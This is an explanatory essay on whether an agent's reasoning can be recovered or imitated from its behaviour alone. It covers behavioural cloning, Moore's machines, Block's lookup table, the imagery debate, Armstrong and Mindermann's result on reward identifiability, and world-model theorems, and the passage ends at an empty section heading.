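# Whether thinking can be imitated from observed behaviour, and what grounding that would need

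## What it would mean to imitate thinking

Imitating thinking means learning how to reason by studying a record of what a reasoner did, without seeing the reasoning itself. Psychologists study something close to this in children and animals that learn by watching others, and engineers encounter it when they train programs on people's writing and recorded actions.

Suppose an author has filled a notebook with thousands of arithmetic problems and their answers, but no working. A learner who never meets the author must use the notebook to learn to think as the author did. One entry reads 403 − 198 = 205. Another reads 612 − 297 = 312, but the correct answer is 315.

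The author's behaviour is everything an outside observer can record: actions, outputs and, if measured, their timing. For an author solving subtraction problems, this is a list of answers. The author's policy is the rule, possibly probabilistic, that maps a situation and the history before it to the next action, which here means from a problem to an answer. A long enough table of problems and answers, with probabilities where the author's answers vary, would state that policy completely without describing any steps of the arithmetic. Internal reasoning is the sequence of intermediate states and operations by which the author gets from the problem to the answer. For 403 − 198, the author might reach 205 by rounding 198 up to 200, subtracting to get 203 and adding back the 2, or by borrowing column by column.

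*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) formalises much the same division. Its agent receives an observation $x$, updates an internal state $z$ by one rule, $\rho(z' \mid z, u, x')$, and picks an action $u$ by another, $\pi(u \mid z)$. Together, the two rules form a policy in the sense above, and the successive values of $z$ are the closest thing in the formalism to internal reasoning. The paper defines behaviour as a probability distribution over trajectories $(x_0, u_0, x_1, u_1, \ldots)$, which do not include $z$ even though every action depends on it.

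### Three aims

"Think as the author did" is ambiguous, and the wrong entry brings the ambiguity out.

A learner who aims to match behaviour has to produce the same outputs as the author in the same situations. Asked for 612 − 297, this learner should write 312. An examiner could test this by holding back some pages of the notebook and counting how often the learner's answers match the author's, mistakes included.

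Acquiring an ability to reason is a different goal. The learner has to solve problems by some reasoning process, but it need not be the author's, so it doesn't matter whether the learner rounds or borrows. For this goal, the right output is 315, and the examiner should set problems unlike any in the notebook.

Recovering the agent's own reasoning means identifying the process that actually produced the behaviour. For the wrong entry, the learner would have to find out, for example, that the author rounded 297 up to 300, got 312 and forgot to add the 3 back. That claim about the author can be false even if the learner never gets a subtraction wrong.

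Cognitive scientists describe the difference between matching and recovering as one between weak and strong equivalence. Dawson (2013) explains in *Mind Body World* that two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built on the same basic operations. His example of success by outputs alone is PARRY, a program from the early 1970s that simulated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists interviewed PARRY and real patients by teletype, and forty other practising psychiatrists who read the transcripts did no better than chance at telling them apart. Even this matching was rather loose, because PARRY did not have to give the same answers as any particular patient.

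Dawson describes an attempt at recovery by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who asked a person to think out loud while solving the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which letters stand for digits and D = 5. The person took twenty minutes and spoke 2,186 words. Newell and Simon turned the transcript into a graph of 238 states of knowledge (one might be "R is odd"), then wrote a program of only 14 rules that generated its own graph. The program accounted for 75 to 80 per cent of the person's graph. But they had built it from the same transcript, so the figure measures how well the program fits one person on one puzzle, not how well it would predict others. The transcript also described the intermediate steps, which the notebook does not.

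Most technical work on imitation does not try to recover the thinking behind behaviour. Jarrett and colleagues observe that its methods either replicate an expert's actions or match the expert's score, and that both are of little help in understanding how a clinician, for instance, makes decisions.

### Learning by copying and learning from reward

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce demonstrated behaviour. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the system learns to predict the demonstrator's next action.

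*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes an early behavioural cloning project on a flight simulator. Three people flew the same flight plan 30 times each while the simulator logged their control actions and the aircraft's state, about 90,000 events in all. The researchers fed one pilot's log at a time to a program that builds decision trees, which produced rules for each control. One such rule was to pull back on the stick during take-off, once the aircraft is moving, until the nose has risen past a certain angle. The researchers then ran the rules as an autopilot.

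The cloning worked, with qualifications. The researchers divided the flight into seven stages and wrote by hand the code that decided when one stage gave way to the next, so the clones didn't have to learn from the data some of what a pilot must keep in mind. The researchers couldn't know what a pilot was reacting to at a given moment, so they paired each action with the state of the aircraft a little earlier. The clones flew more smoothly than the pilots because simplifying the decision trees removed human slips, which means that, strictly speaking, they failed to match the pilots' behaviour. The clones also had no representation of goals, and Bain and Sammut report that a clone could fail entirely in a situation outside the range of the logs.

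The first skills to be cloned also involved little deliberate thought. In *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, Michie and Camacho (1994) chose real-time control because its practitioners ordinarily cannot explain what they do. Sammut (1996) called such skills "sub-cognitive" in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*. Cloning someone who works things out step by step demands more of the method than these early tasks did.

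In its modern form, behavioural cloning maximises the log-probability of the demonstrated action given the situation:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded pairs, $s$ a situation, $a$ the action the demonstrator took in it, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ the probability that the learner, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to that action. If the learner gives the author's answer a probability of 0.9, that entry contributes about −0.1 to the sum; at 0.01 it contributes about −4.6. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the total. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) describes the same objective as minimising, with enough data, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) between expert and learner, averaged over the situations that the expert visited.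 The sum takes no account of the author's working or of whether the answer is correct, so for 612 − 297 the objective favours the recorded answer, 312, over the correct one, 315.

The objective also doesn't settle what the learner should do with a new problem. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) gives the exact solution for a learner that treats every situation separately. The solution is a lookup table that copies the expert's frequencies where there is a record and guesses uniformly everywhere else. Such a learner would fit the notebook perfectly but guess at random on a new problem such as 518 − 199. The paper also bounds how far this kind of clone's expected score can fall below the expert's. For tasks of $H$ steps, $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible situations and $N$ demonstrations, the bound is of order $\min\{H, |\mathcal{S}|H^2/N\}$. A notebook problem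 takes one step, so the bound becomes $\min\{1, |\mathcal{S}|/N\}$, which guarantees nothing as long as there are more possible problems than entries. If a learner does handle new problems sensibly, that is because of the kinds of rule it can represent and the way training selects among them.

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) imagines training a transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, to copy the moves of another program as that program learns a video game over a million rounds. He thinks an ideal imitator, able to consider every computable procedure, would converge on the learning program itself. A transformer with its parameters frozen after training can only converge on the closest transformer computation, and Byrnes doubts that this is close enough to go on learning as the original did. Some commenters replied that a language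 model could carry its learning forward in notes to itself. Byrnes describes a test of his argument, in which a model that has never encountered linear algebra gets the textbooks to read, but he says that nobody has run it.

Reinforcement learning dispenses with the demonstrator. It trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its own actions, and in the standard formulation it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

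where $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the notebook case, a teacher would mark the learner's own attempts right or wrong. The author's answers drop out, and 315 earns the mark. Byrnes points to programs that get better and better at Atari games in this way without any expert play to copy.

Developers often use the two methods together. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei describes imitation as a way to get a model to solve anything at all. After that, he writes, developers generally avoid it, because a model's strengths differ from people's and it uses them best by learning from its own attempts. This advice is about acquiring an ability, and somebody who wanted the original author's reasoning would have reason to worry, since reward gives the learner no incentive to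 stay near that author's methods.

### Copying a movement and copying a result

Psychologists use "imitation" more narrowly than engineers do. Heyes (2021), in *Imitation*, defines it as copying the form of another's body movements, meaning how the body parts move relative to one another. If one baboon picks up a stick by curling all four fingers around it, and a second baboon, after watching, picks up a stick with its fingertips, the second has not imitated the first, although both now hold sticks. Reproducing what happens to the object is called emulation.

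By that standard, a learner who reproduces the notebook's answers is emulating, because the learner has never seen the author's working, which corresponds to the movement.

Emulation can still teach a great deal. Heyes describes experiments in which a chain of groups built towers out of raw spaghetti. Some groups watched the previous group at work and others saw only the finished tower, but the towers gained as much height and strength over successive groups either way. She suggests that, for tools at least, this is because a tool's success depends on its shape, and a novice can discover workable movements by handling the materials. However, height and strength measure the builders' ability, not whether later builders found the earlier builders' technique. The builders could also experiment with the spaghetti, and a reader of the notebook may or may not have an equivalent.

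### Three kinds of evidence

An observer can have different kinds of evidence about how the author thinks. In passive observation, the observer learns from a record they had no part in choosing, such as the notebook or an afternoon spent watching baboons. If the second baboon had used the same grip as the first, it could have been by chance or because there was no other practical way to hold those sticks.

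Intervention means changing the agent's situation, or setting it a chosen task, to see how its behaviour changes. In the two-action test, which Heyes calls the gold standard for detecting imitation, experimenters show an observer one of two grips and check whether it tends to use the same one. A learner who had the author's address could do something similar by posting two sets of twenty subtractions, one in which the second number is just below a multiple of a hundred and one in which it is not, and comparing the author's mistakes on each.

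Access to internals means looking at the states inside the agent while it works. For neural networks, this is the field of mechanistic interpretability, which studies what a trained network concretely computes. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* cites a team at the AI company Anthropic that examined how its language model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Training a language model to predict the next word of human text closely resembles behavioural cloning, with words as the actions. The essay argues that this training objective does not determine what happens inside the model, which need not work by anything that looks like prediction, much as a person doing algebra has no sense of predicting the next symbol. It also grants that the insides of such systems are notoriously confusing, so access alone does not explain how they work.

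Newell and Simon's work with a puzzle-solver combined intervention with observation. They intervened by choosing the task and asking for the commentary, but the commentary was speech, which is behaviour even when it is about the speaker's own thoughts.

An observer can sometimes fill gaps in a passive record. *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018) starts with demonstrations that show only a sequence of situations, infers the most likely action between consecutive situations, and then applies ordinary behavioural cloning. The inference relies on a model of how actions change situations. To infer missing thoughts in the same way, the learner would need a model of how thoughts lead to answers.

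### What the signs stand for

So far the learner has been able to read the notebook. Suppose instead that the author used private marks, so that each entry is a row of unfamiliar shapes. The learner then has a symbol stream, a sequence of signs without a semantics. A semantics specifies what the signs stand for and the conditions under which statements made with them are true. Grounding is a connection between signs and things outside the sign system that gives the signs their meaning, as when somebody matches a mark to a pile of three stones. Thompson (2012) separates the question of what fixes the meaning of a system's symbols from the question of what fixes its formal structure, which for the notebook would include which shapes count as the same sign. A system can do a lot with the form of its symbols alone. In Dawson's example, a chess program only needs to identify a token as type "knight"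 to apply the knight's moves to it.

Two arguments support opposite answers to whether thinking could be produced from such records. The first is from evolution. Natural selection had no thoughts to copy. It acted on how organisms fared, which depended on what they did, and it produced creatures that think. A process with access only to behaviour and its results can therefore produce thinking, so the absence of thoughts from the record need not prevent it.

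The argument from meaning is that whether one statement supports another depends on what both mean, and a stream of symbols alone does not reveal those meanings. An observer must therefore have some grounding for the symbols before inferring any reasoning from them.

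## Why different reasoning can produce the same behaviour

Neither argument addresses an earlier difficulty. Even if an observer could read every sign in the record and have as much of it as they liked, several different processes might have produced exactly that record, and then nothing in it would be evidence for one over another. The difficulty is easiest to see in very simple machines, because their entire workings can be described in a few lines.

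### Two machines that count

Edward Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, asked what an experimenter can learn about a sealed device by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs. Each of his machines has a finite number of states. At each step, the machine takes in one symbol, moves to a new state determined by its old state and that symbol, and produces an output determined by the new state alone.

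A machine of this kind can report whether it has received an odd number of 1s. It needs two states, E and O, and starts in E. A 0 leaves it in the same state, and a 1 switches it to the other. It shows "even" in E and "odd" in O.

Another machine has four states, numbered 0 to 3, and starts in state 0. Again, an input of 0 changes nothing, but an input of 1 moves this machine to the next state, or from state 3 back to state 0. It therefore counts 1s modulo 4, so its state is the remainder when the number of 1s so far is divided by four. It shows "even" in states 0 and 2, and "odd" in states 1 and 3. Given the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, the machines run as follows.

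| Input | Parity machine | Modulo-4 counter | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | E | 0 | even |
| 1 | O | 1 | odd |
| 1 | E | 2 | even |
| 0 | E | 2 | even |
| 1 | O | 3 | odd |
| 1 | E | 0 | even |

No other input sequence would separate them either. We can pair state E with counter states 0 and 2, and state O with counter states 1 and 3, so that paired states show the same output. The machines start in paired states, a 0 moves neither of them, and a 1 moves both to the other pairing, so their outputs match after every input. Yet after two 1s the parity machine is back in its starting state and the counter is not. The counter stores whether the remainder is 0 or 2, which never affects its output.

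Moore also worked out what an experimenter can recover. If every state of a machine can be reached from every other, exactly one machine with the same behaviour has the fewest states, apart from the names of the states. Someone with a full description of a machine can find this smallest one by grouping the states that show the same output, then splitting any group in which the same input sends two members to different groups, until no group splits. For the counter, the groups are {0, 2} and {1, 3}. A 1 sends both members of each group to the other group, so nothing splits, and merging each group into one state gives the parity machine.

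A small change to the outputs would make the count visible. If the counter instead showed "yes" in state 0 and "no" everywhere else, state 3 could be told apart from states 1 and 2, because a 1 takes it to "yes". State 2 could then be told apart from state 1, so the smallest equivalent machine would need all four states.

An experimenter who has only the sealed device can arrive at the same smallest machine, but only under demanding conditions. The device must always respond the same way to the same input in the same state. The experimenter must choose the inputs, and must either be able to restart the device or know that no input traps it in a subset of its states. Most importantly, the experimenter must know an upper limit on the number of states. If two machines with at most four states each ever behave differently, they differ on some sequence of at most seven inputs. So if the device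 has at most four states and a restart button, trying all 128 sequences of seven 0s and 1s is enough to identify the smallest machine.

Without a limit on the number of states a machine can have, testing cannot fully determine its behaviour. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine with different behaviour would have given the same results. For example, a machine that reports whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s, but jams at the millionth, passes every test with fewer 1s. Even with the limit, testing can be impractical. If a device behaves unusually only after one particular sequence of forty 0s and 1s, like a combination lock, a tester may have to try about a trillion sequences to find it.

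The reader of the notebook is much worse off than Moore's experimenter, because the reader chose none of the problems and knows no limit on the number of states the author's mind can have. But even a perfect experiment can misidentify the mechanism. If the sealed device contains the counter, the experimenter ends up with a description of the parity machine, which predicts every output correctly but works differently from the counter.

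### A table in place of thought

The counter does some arithmetic, but a more extreme machine could store a response for every possible input. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy mentioned this possibility in their preface to the volume that contained Moore's paper. The philosopher Ned Block worked out how such a machine could hold a conversation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

Block imagines a list of every string of sentences that two people could type to each other in an hour. Programmers keep only the strings in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To keep the character consistent, they might decide what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, a very simple machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the strings that begin with those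 three sentences and types out a fourth. It never works out an answer, so if it produces a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun beforehand.

Block says that such a machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it came about. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects this reasoning and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the nature of its processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, an observer could in principle tell from the machine's behaviour that it isn't intelligent. But Block stipulates that every reply within the hour is sensible, so the transcript would presumably not be enough. A weaker claim than Block's is enough to make it difficult to recover the agent's reasoning, namely that the same transcript could come from somebody thinking or from a search through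 a list.

The obvious reply is that nobody could store the list. A conversation of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 can go

$$10{,}000^{100} = 10^{400}$$

ways, and the observable universe contains something like $10^{80}$ atoms. Many of those strings are gibberish, but leaving out the gibberish doesn't help much. Block himself, allowing only $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words and a hundred sentences in an hour, gets $10^{1500}$ strings. An observer who knows that the other party fits in a room can therefore rule the table out.

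Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. That is a fair answer in his own dispute, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what is producing the conversation. He also suggests that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, so that a volume the size of a head could hold the tapes. More practically, he suggests shrinking the table. The machine could store a branching tree instead of separate strings, which avoids repeating their shared beginnings. The conversation could be limited to the 850 words of Basic English. And since real people get bored and misread things, a modest tree with some stock evasions might do as well as most people.

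Restricting the vocabulary to Basic English reduces the number of possible 100-word strings from $10^{400}$ to about $10^{293}$. A tree needs branches only for what the interrogator might type, so if the interrogator supplies half of the words, it needs about $10^{146}$ branches. With the full vocabulary and one entry per atom, a table would use every atom in the universe after twenty words. So the reply that a complete table would need too much memory succeeds for any open conversation of ordinary length. Block concedes that tricks for saving memory only postpone the combinatorial explosion, but he thinks they might postpone it long enough to get through a test.

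The reply fails for small domains, where a limit on memory doesn't rule out a table. There are 405,450 subtraction problems in which both numbers have three digits and the answer is not negative. Any phone could store the answers to all of them, including whatever mistakes the notebook's author would make.

A limit on memory also rules out only lookup tables. Block describes a computer that calculates the paths of all the particles in a person's body and moves a robot's fingers accordingly. The computer may be impossible to build for other reasons, but its memory needn't grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer, because it solves the same equations repeatedly. Block argues that the computer isn't doing philosophy when the person it simulates is. Whether or not he is right, it would produce the same words by a different process. Rounding and borrowing, the two ways of doing 403 −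 198, both take little enough memory for a person to do them mentally, so a memory limit doesn't rule out either one.

A limit on memory is a fact about the inside of the agent. Block makes a similar point about Newell and Simon, who held that the task of intelligence is to keep search from growing exponentially. He says that adding this requirement to a definition of intelligence puts a condition on internal processing, so the definition is no longer based on behaviour alone.

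### Trading one mental format for another

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1970s, when they argued about mental images. Some held that people think about shapes using something like pictures, others that they use something like sentences describing them. An experiment by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had seemed to favour pictures. They asked people whether two drawings showed the same solid object from different angles. The time people took to answer rose linearly with the angle between the two views, as if they were rotating a picture in their heads.

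John Anderson (1978), in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural data could not settle the matter, because a theorist can offset a change in the assumed representation with a change in the assumed process. Suppose that on the picture theory a person encodes a drawing as a picture $r$, and a mental process $g$ turns it into a new picture $g(r)$, from which the person reads off a response. Let $f$ be a translation from pictures into descriptions that loses nothing, so that $f^{-1}$ translates back. The rival theory stores the description $f(r)$ and uses the process

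$$g^* = f \circ g \circ f^{-1}$$

which translates the description into a picture, applies $g$ and translates the result into a description again. Then $g^*(f(r)) = f(g(r))$, so whenever the picture theory predicts a certain picture, the rival predicts the matching description, and both predict the same response.

By this reasoning, the notebook's author might think in Roman numerals. To work out 403 − 198, this author holds CDIII and CXCVIII in mind, converts them to ordinary digits, borrows column by column, stores the answer as CCV and converts it again to write down 205. Any mistake in the borrowing still appears in the written answer. The claim that the author thinks in Roman numerals has no consequences for behaviour without a further claim about what the author does with them. Anderson did allow that physiological evidence might settle whether mental representations are pictures or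 descriptions.

Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Validating Computational Models*, and Frederick Hayes-Roth, in *Distinguishing Theories of Representation*, answered him the following year. Between them, they argued that giving the same answers does not guarantee taking the same time, because the translations $f$ and $f^{-1}$ themselves take time, and that a rival theory built this way is implausible, because it works only by containing the original theory.

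The objection about timing is strong when the two formats make different tasks easy. To tell whether a number is odd, someone who uses ordinary digits needs to look only at the last one. Someone who uses tally marks has to go through the whole row, which takes about a hundred times as long for 900 as for 9. If people answer equally quickly for both, they are probably not going through tally marks. A defender of the tally-mark explanation could claim that people go through the marks too fast to measure with a stopwatch, but that claim would become absurd for a large enough number.

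Although a slow process cannot imitate a fast one, a fast process can imitate a slow one by waiting, so slow answers are weak evidence of a slow process. An author who looked up every answer in a table, then paused for as long as borrowing would have taken, would match both the borrower's answers and the borrower's times. The second complaint applies here, because nobody would believe in such an author. The complaint is sensible, but it relies on a judgement about what minds are likely to be like, which the observer held before looking at any answers.

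Judgements of this sort can also be less one-sided than they look. In Shepard and Metzler's data, response time rises in a straight line with the angle of rotation. This seems to count against the description theory, since computing new coordinates for a turn of 80 degrees need take no longer than for a turn of 20, and the theorist has to add small steps just to fit the data. But the picture theorist also has to explain why a mental picture, which isn't a solid object, must pass through the angles in between.

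### Splitting a policy into wants and planning

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even a complete record of an agent's behaviour does not determine what the agent wants or how well it pursues its goals. These are coarser questions than which individual steps its reasoning took.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer from a person's behaviour which reward the person is pursuing. The methods usually assume that the person acts optimally, or optimally apart from random noise. But people depart from rationality in systematic ways. An observer who drops the assumption has to infer both the reward and how the person turns that reward into action.

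In the paper, a reward function $R$ gives a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every state. A planner $p$ takes a reward function as its input and returns a policy. All of the person's competence and bias goes into the planner. If the person's policy is $\pi$, a pair of planner and reward is compatible with it when

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer knows $\pi$ perfectly and knows how actions change the environment. If the observer still cannot determine something, the reason is not a shortage of data.

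The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner returns $\pi$ when given that reward function. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. The policy alone therefore places no restriction on the reward.

This planner, which ignores its input, belongs to one of three planner-reward pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. They write it $p_\pi$ and combine it with a reward of zero everywhere. The other two pairs use a reward $R_\pi$ that is 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for every other action. A greedy planner $p_g$, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, reproduces the policy when given $R_\pi$. So does the opposite planner, which always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, when given $-R_\pi$.

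For the notebook's entry 612 − 297 = 312, the reward $R_\pi$ gives 1 to writing 312 and 0 to any other answer, including 315. The greedy planner picks 312 because it scores highest. Under $-R_\pi$, writing 312 scores −1 and everything else scores 0, so a planner that seeks the minimum also picks 312. The same reversal works for any pair of planner and reward, including the true one, because negating the reward and reversing how the planner uses it cancel out. The following accounts all fit every page of the notebook.

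| Planner and reward | What it implies about the author |
|---|---|
| Ordinary account, $(p, R)$ | Wants correct answers and sometimes slips |
| Indifferent planner, $(p_\pi, 0)$ | Wants nothing and writes these answers regardless |
| Greedy planner, $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | Wants to write exactly these answers, 312 included, and never fails |
| Anti-greedy planner, $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | Wants above all not to write these answers, and always does the worst thing available |
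| Ordinary account reversed, $(-p, -R)$ | Wants wrong answers and is so bad at getting them that most come out right |

Only the first account sounds sane. When several hypotheses fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, but the paper's main result is that this preference does not help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the thing being measured.

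Their argument has two steps. Any compatible pair already contains the policy, since applying the planner to the reward produces it, and the instruction to do so is short. From the policy, a few more short instructions build each of the degenerate pairs. "Give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to the rest, then choose the highest" is nearly the whole recipe for the greedy one. So for any compatible pair $(p, R)$,

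$$K(p_g, R_\pi) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where $c$ is a small constant that covers those instructions, and the same holds for the other degenerate pairs. To invent some figures, if the true account of a person took a million bits and the instructions took 200, a degenerate account would need at most 1,000,200. The true account cannot beat it by more than 200 bits. The reversed account is equally close, because adding two minus signs to a long program hardly lengthens it.

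Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the true account is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, so that a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong account. In one of their examples, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. An account that treats this as a bias has to state its size in each case, which means deciding what people would have paid without it, and the policy contains only what they did pay. The paper also cites evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that people disagree about which choices are rational and sometimes change their minds. This makes it plausible that a sensible account contains information the policy lacks, but it doesn't establish how much. Even without the conjecture, the near-tie in length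 is a serious problem for choosing an account by its simplicity.

The result depends on the language used to write the programs. In a language designed so that a single symbol stands for the true pair, the true pair would be the simplest. This exception is of little use to an observer, who would have to know the true pair to design such a language. The paper acknowledges the dependence and restricts its claims to "reasonable" languages, in which instructions like the ones above are short, but notes that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem.

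Other fixes also fail. If simplicity is measured by a program's running time as well as its length, $(p_\pi, 0)$ is still about as simple as any other pair, and so are the other two degenerate pairs if planners can read the program that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes these three pairs, but one can build others, for instance by using the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy one in the other half. Paying the author a pound for each correct answer and observing the result would not help either, because the policy already covers every situation, including those in which somebody offers money, and the degenerate pairs reproduce all of it.

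These differences matter when somebody acts on the author's behalf. A helper that accepted the ordinary account would correct 312 to 315, while one that accepted the reversed account would try to make the right answers wrong.

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that the observer cannot deduce from observations. They concern which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One example is that people mostly do what serves their aims, apart from random slips, though Armstrong and Mindermann consider this too strong because many slips are not random. People judge each other's wants and failings every day and often agree. Since the theorem applies to them too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions.

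Looking inside an agent can help distinguish between different reasoning that produces the same behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confident manner that he holds the winning pair. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anybody who could read the program could tell which reasoning Alice used, provided that the variable named as her chance of winning really represented that chance.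 Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this is the old problem of grounding symbols, applied to the agent's internal variables.

A planner is only a function from rewards to policies, so two people with the same planner and the same reward could still reach the same policy by different steps, as the parity machine and the counter do. An observer with all the right normative assumptions would know what the agent wanted and how well it planned, but would still face Moore's problem about how the planning worked.

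### Networks that learn one task in different ways

These examples are all constructed, but Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) found in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* that real learning systems often don't settle on a single method for each task either. A recurrent network is a neural network that carries its internal state from one moment to the next, which suits it to tasks that involve memory or timing.

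The smallest network in the study had two artificial neurons and four adjustable connections. Its state had to start at one given point and be at another ten time units later, and training measured nothing else. From 10,000 random starting values, training arrived at several kinds of solution, all of which put the state in the right place at time ten. In one, the state comes to rest near the target. In another, it settles into a loop that runs close to the target, and in a third, it passes through the target at the right moment and then fades to zero.

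Turner and colleagues then trained 400 networks, each with 20 to 50 neurons, on each of three tasks from neuroscience. In one task, the network receives two pulses, Ready and Set, separated by 20 to 50 time steps, and must produce a Go pulse after an equal interval. One network used separate regions of its internal state space for the two intervals. Another used a single path for both, starting a countdown from the longest interval at Ready and jumping back to an earlier point when Set arrived. The two networks had the same architecture and training settings, and both did the task well.

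Intervals longer than any in training revealed the difference. In the network with the single path, the countdown ended before Set arrived, so the network produced a Go pulse too early. The other network's state cycled until Set arrived. In a task that required comparing the sizes of two pulses, some networks stored the first size as a nearly constant state and others as an oscillation. When the pulses were larger and the delays longer than in training, the answers from one of the oscillating networks also oscillated.

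These networks agree on the range of inputs they learned from but often disagree beyond it. An observer who could choose the inputs could therefore sometimes tell them apart, whereas no test can separate the parity machine and the counter. A passive record from inside that range would not be enough. When Turner and colleagues reduced each network's workings to a diagram of its main states and transitions, all 400 networks for a task fell into only a handful of types.

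It is unclear how common such variety is. Turner and colleagues cite an earlier study of thousands of recurrent networks that reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that the underlying computation was largely the same across networks, even though its geometry varied. They think the conflict is probably due to the choice of tasks and their own use of unexpected inputs. If so, a study that tests networks only on familiar inputs may overestimate how alike they are.

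### Which of the three aims is blocked

None of these examples rules out matching behaviour. The parity machine matches the counter perfectly, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who can already predict everything the person will do. A learner can also still acquire an ability to reason, since any process that solves new problems counts. Block's table only makes it harder to verify that the learner has done so, because a learner with all 405,450 answers stored would pass any examination on three-digit subtraction but fail on the first four-digit problem.

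These results show that behaviour alone does not identify the agent's own reasoning, because more than one process could have produced it. Behaviour can still rule out many processes. A device that behaves like the parity machine must have at least two states, slow processes cannot account for fast answers, and a sufficiently capable policy may even reveal what its agent knows about the effects of its actions. The entry 612 − 297 = 312 rules out an author who always subtracts correctly and writes down the result. Attributing the error to a slip in rounding requires knowledge from outside the notebook, most likely of how people usually subtract.

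## What behaviour does reveal about the process behind it

An observer who cannot tell which of several processes produced some behaviour can still look for what those processes have in common. For example, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, meaning enough information to predict what its actions will lead to. An observer who sets the goals can extract that model from the agent's choices alone.

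The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour could arise without any internal model, because an agent can consult the world itself. If Richens and colleagues are right, agents that are good at a range of multi-step goals must have an internal model.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and is fully observed, meaning the agent always sees which state it is in. In each state, the agent chooses among at least two actions. The environment is also Markov, so the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$ depends only on $s$, $s'$ and $a$. This probability doesn't change over time. Some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other, so the agent can recover from any mistake. The world model that the theorem recovers consists of an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ for each possible transition.

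A goal is an instruction to bring about certain states or take certain actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences or offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must either carry out a series of repair steps on a faulty machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. Richens and colleagues assume that the same history and goal always produce the same action. They also assume a limit on the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$,

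$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

where $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the agent's failure rate. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time and $\delta$ is 0.25, the agent has to achieve it at least 60 per cent of the time. This is an assumption about competence only. The agent may plan, follow habits or look up its actions in a table.

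Given all this, the policy determines an estimate of every transition probability. If $p$ is the true value of one of them and $\hat{p}$ is its estimate, then for any $n$ above 1

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{1-\delta}}$$

The estimates improve as the agent becomes more competent or handles longer goals. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the error shrinks roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$. Even an agent that rarely succeeds can reveal a lot if its goals are long enough. For example, if an agent succeeded only one per cent as often as the best possible agent on goals of depth 4,201, we could still use its choices to estimate a transition probability of 0.7 to within 0.1.

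### Extracting a probability from an agent's choices

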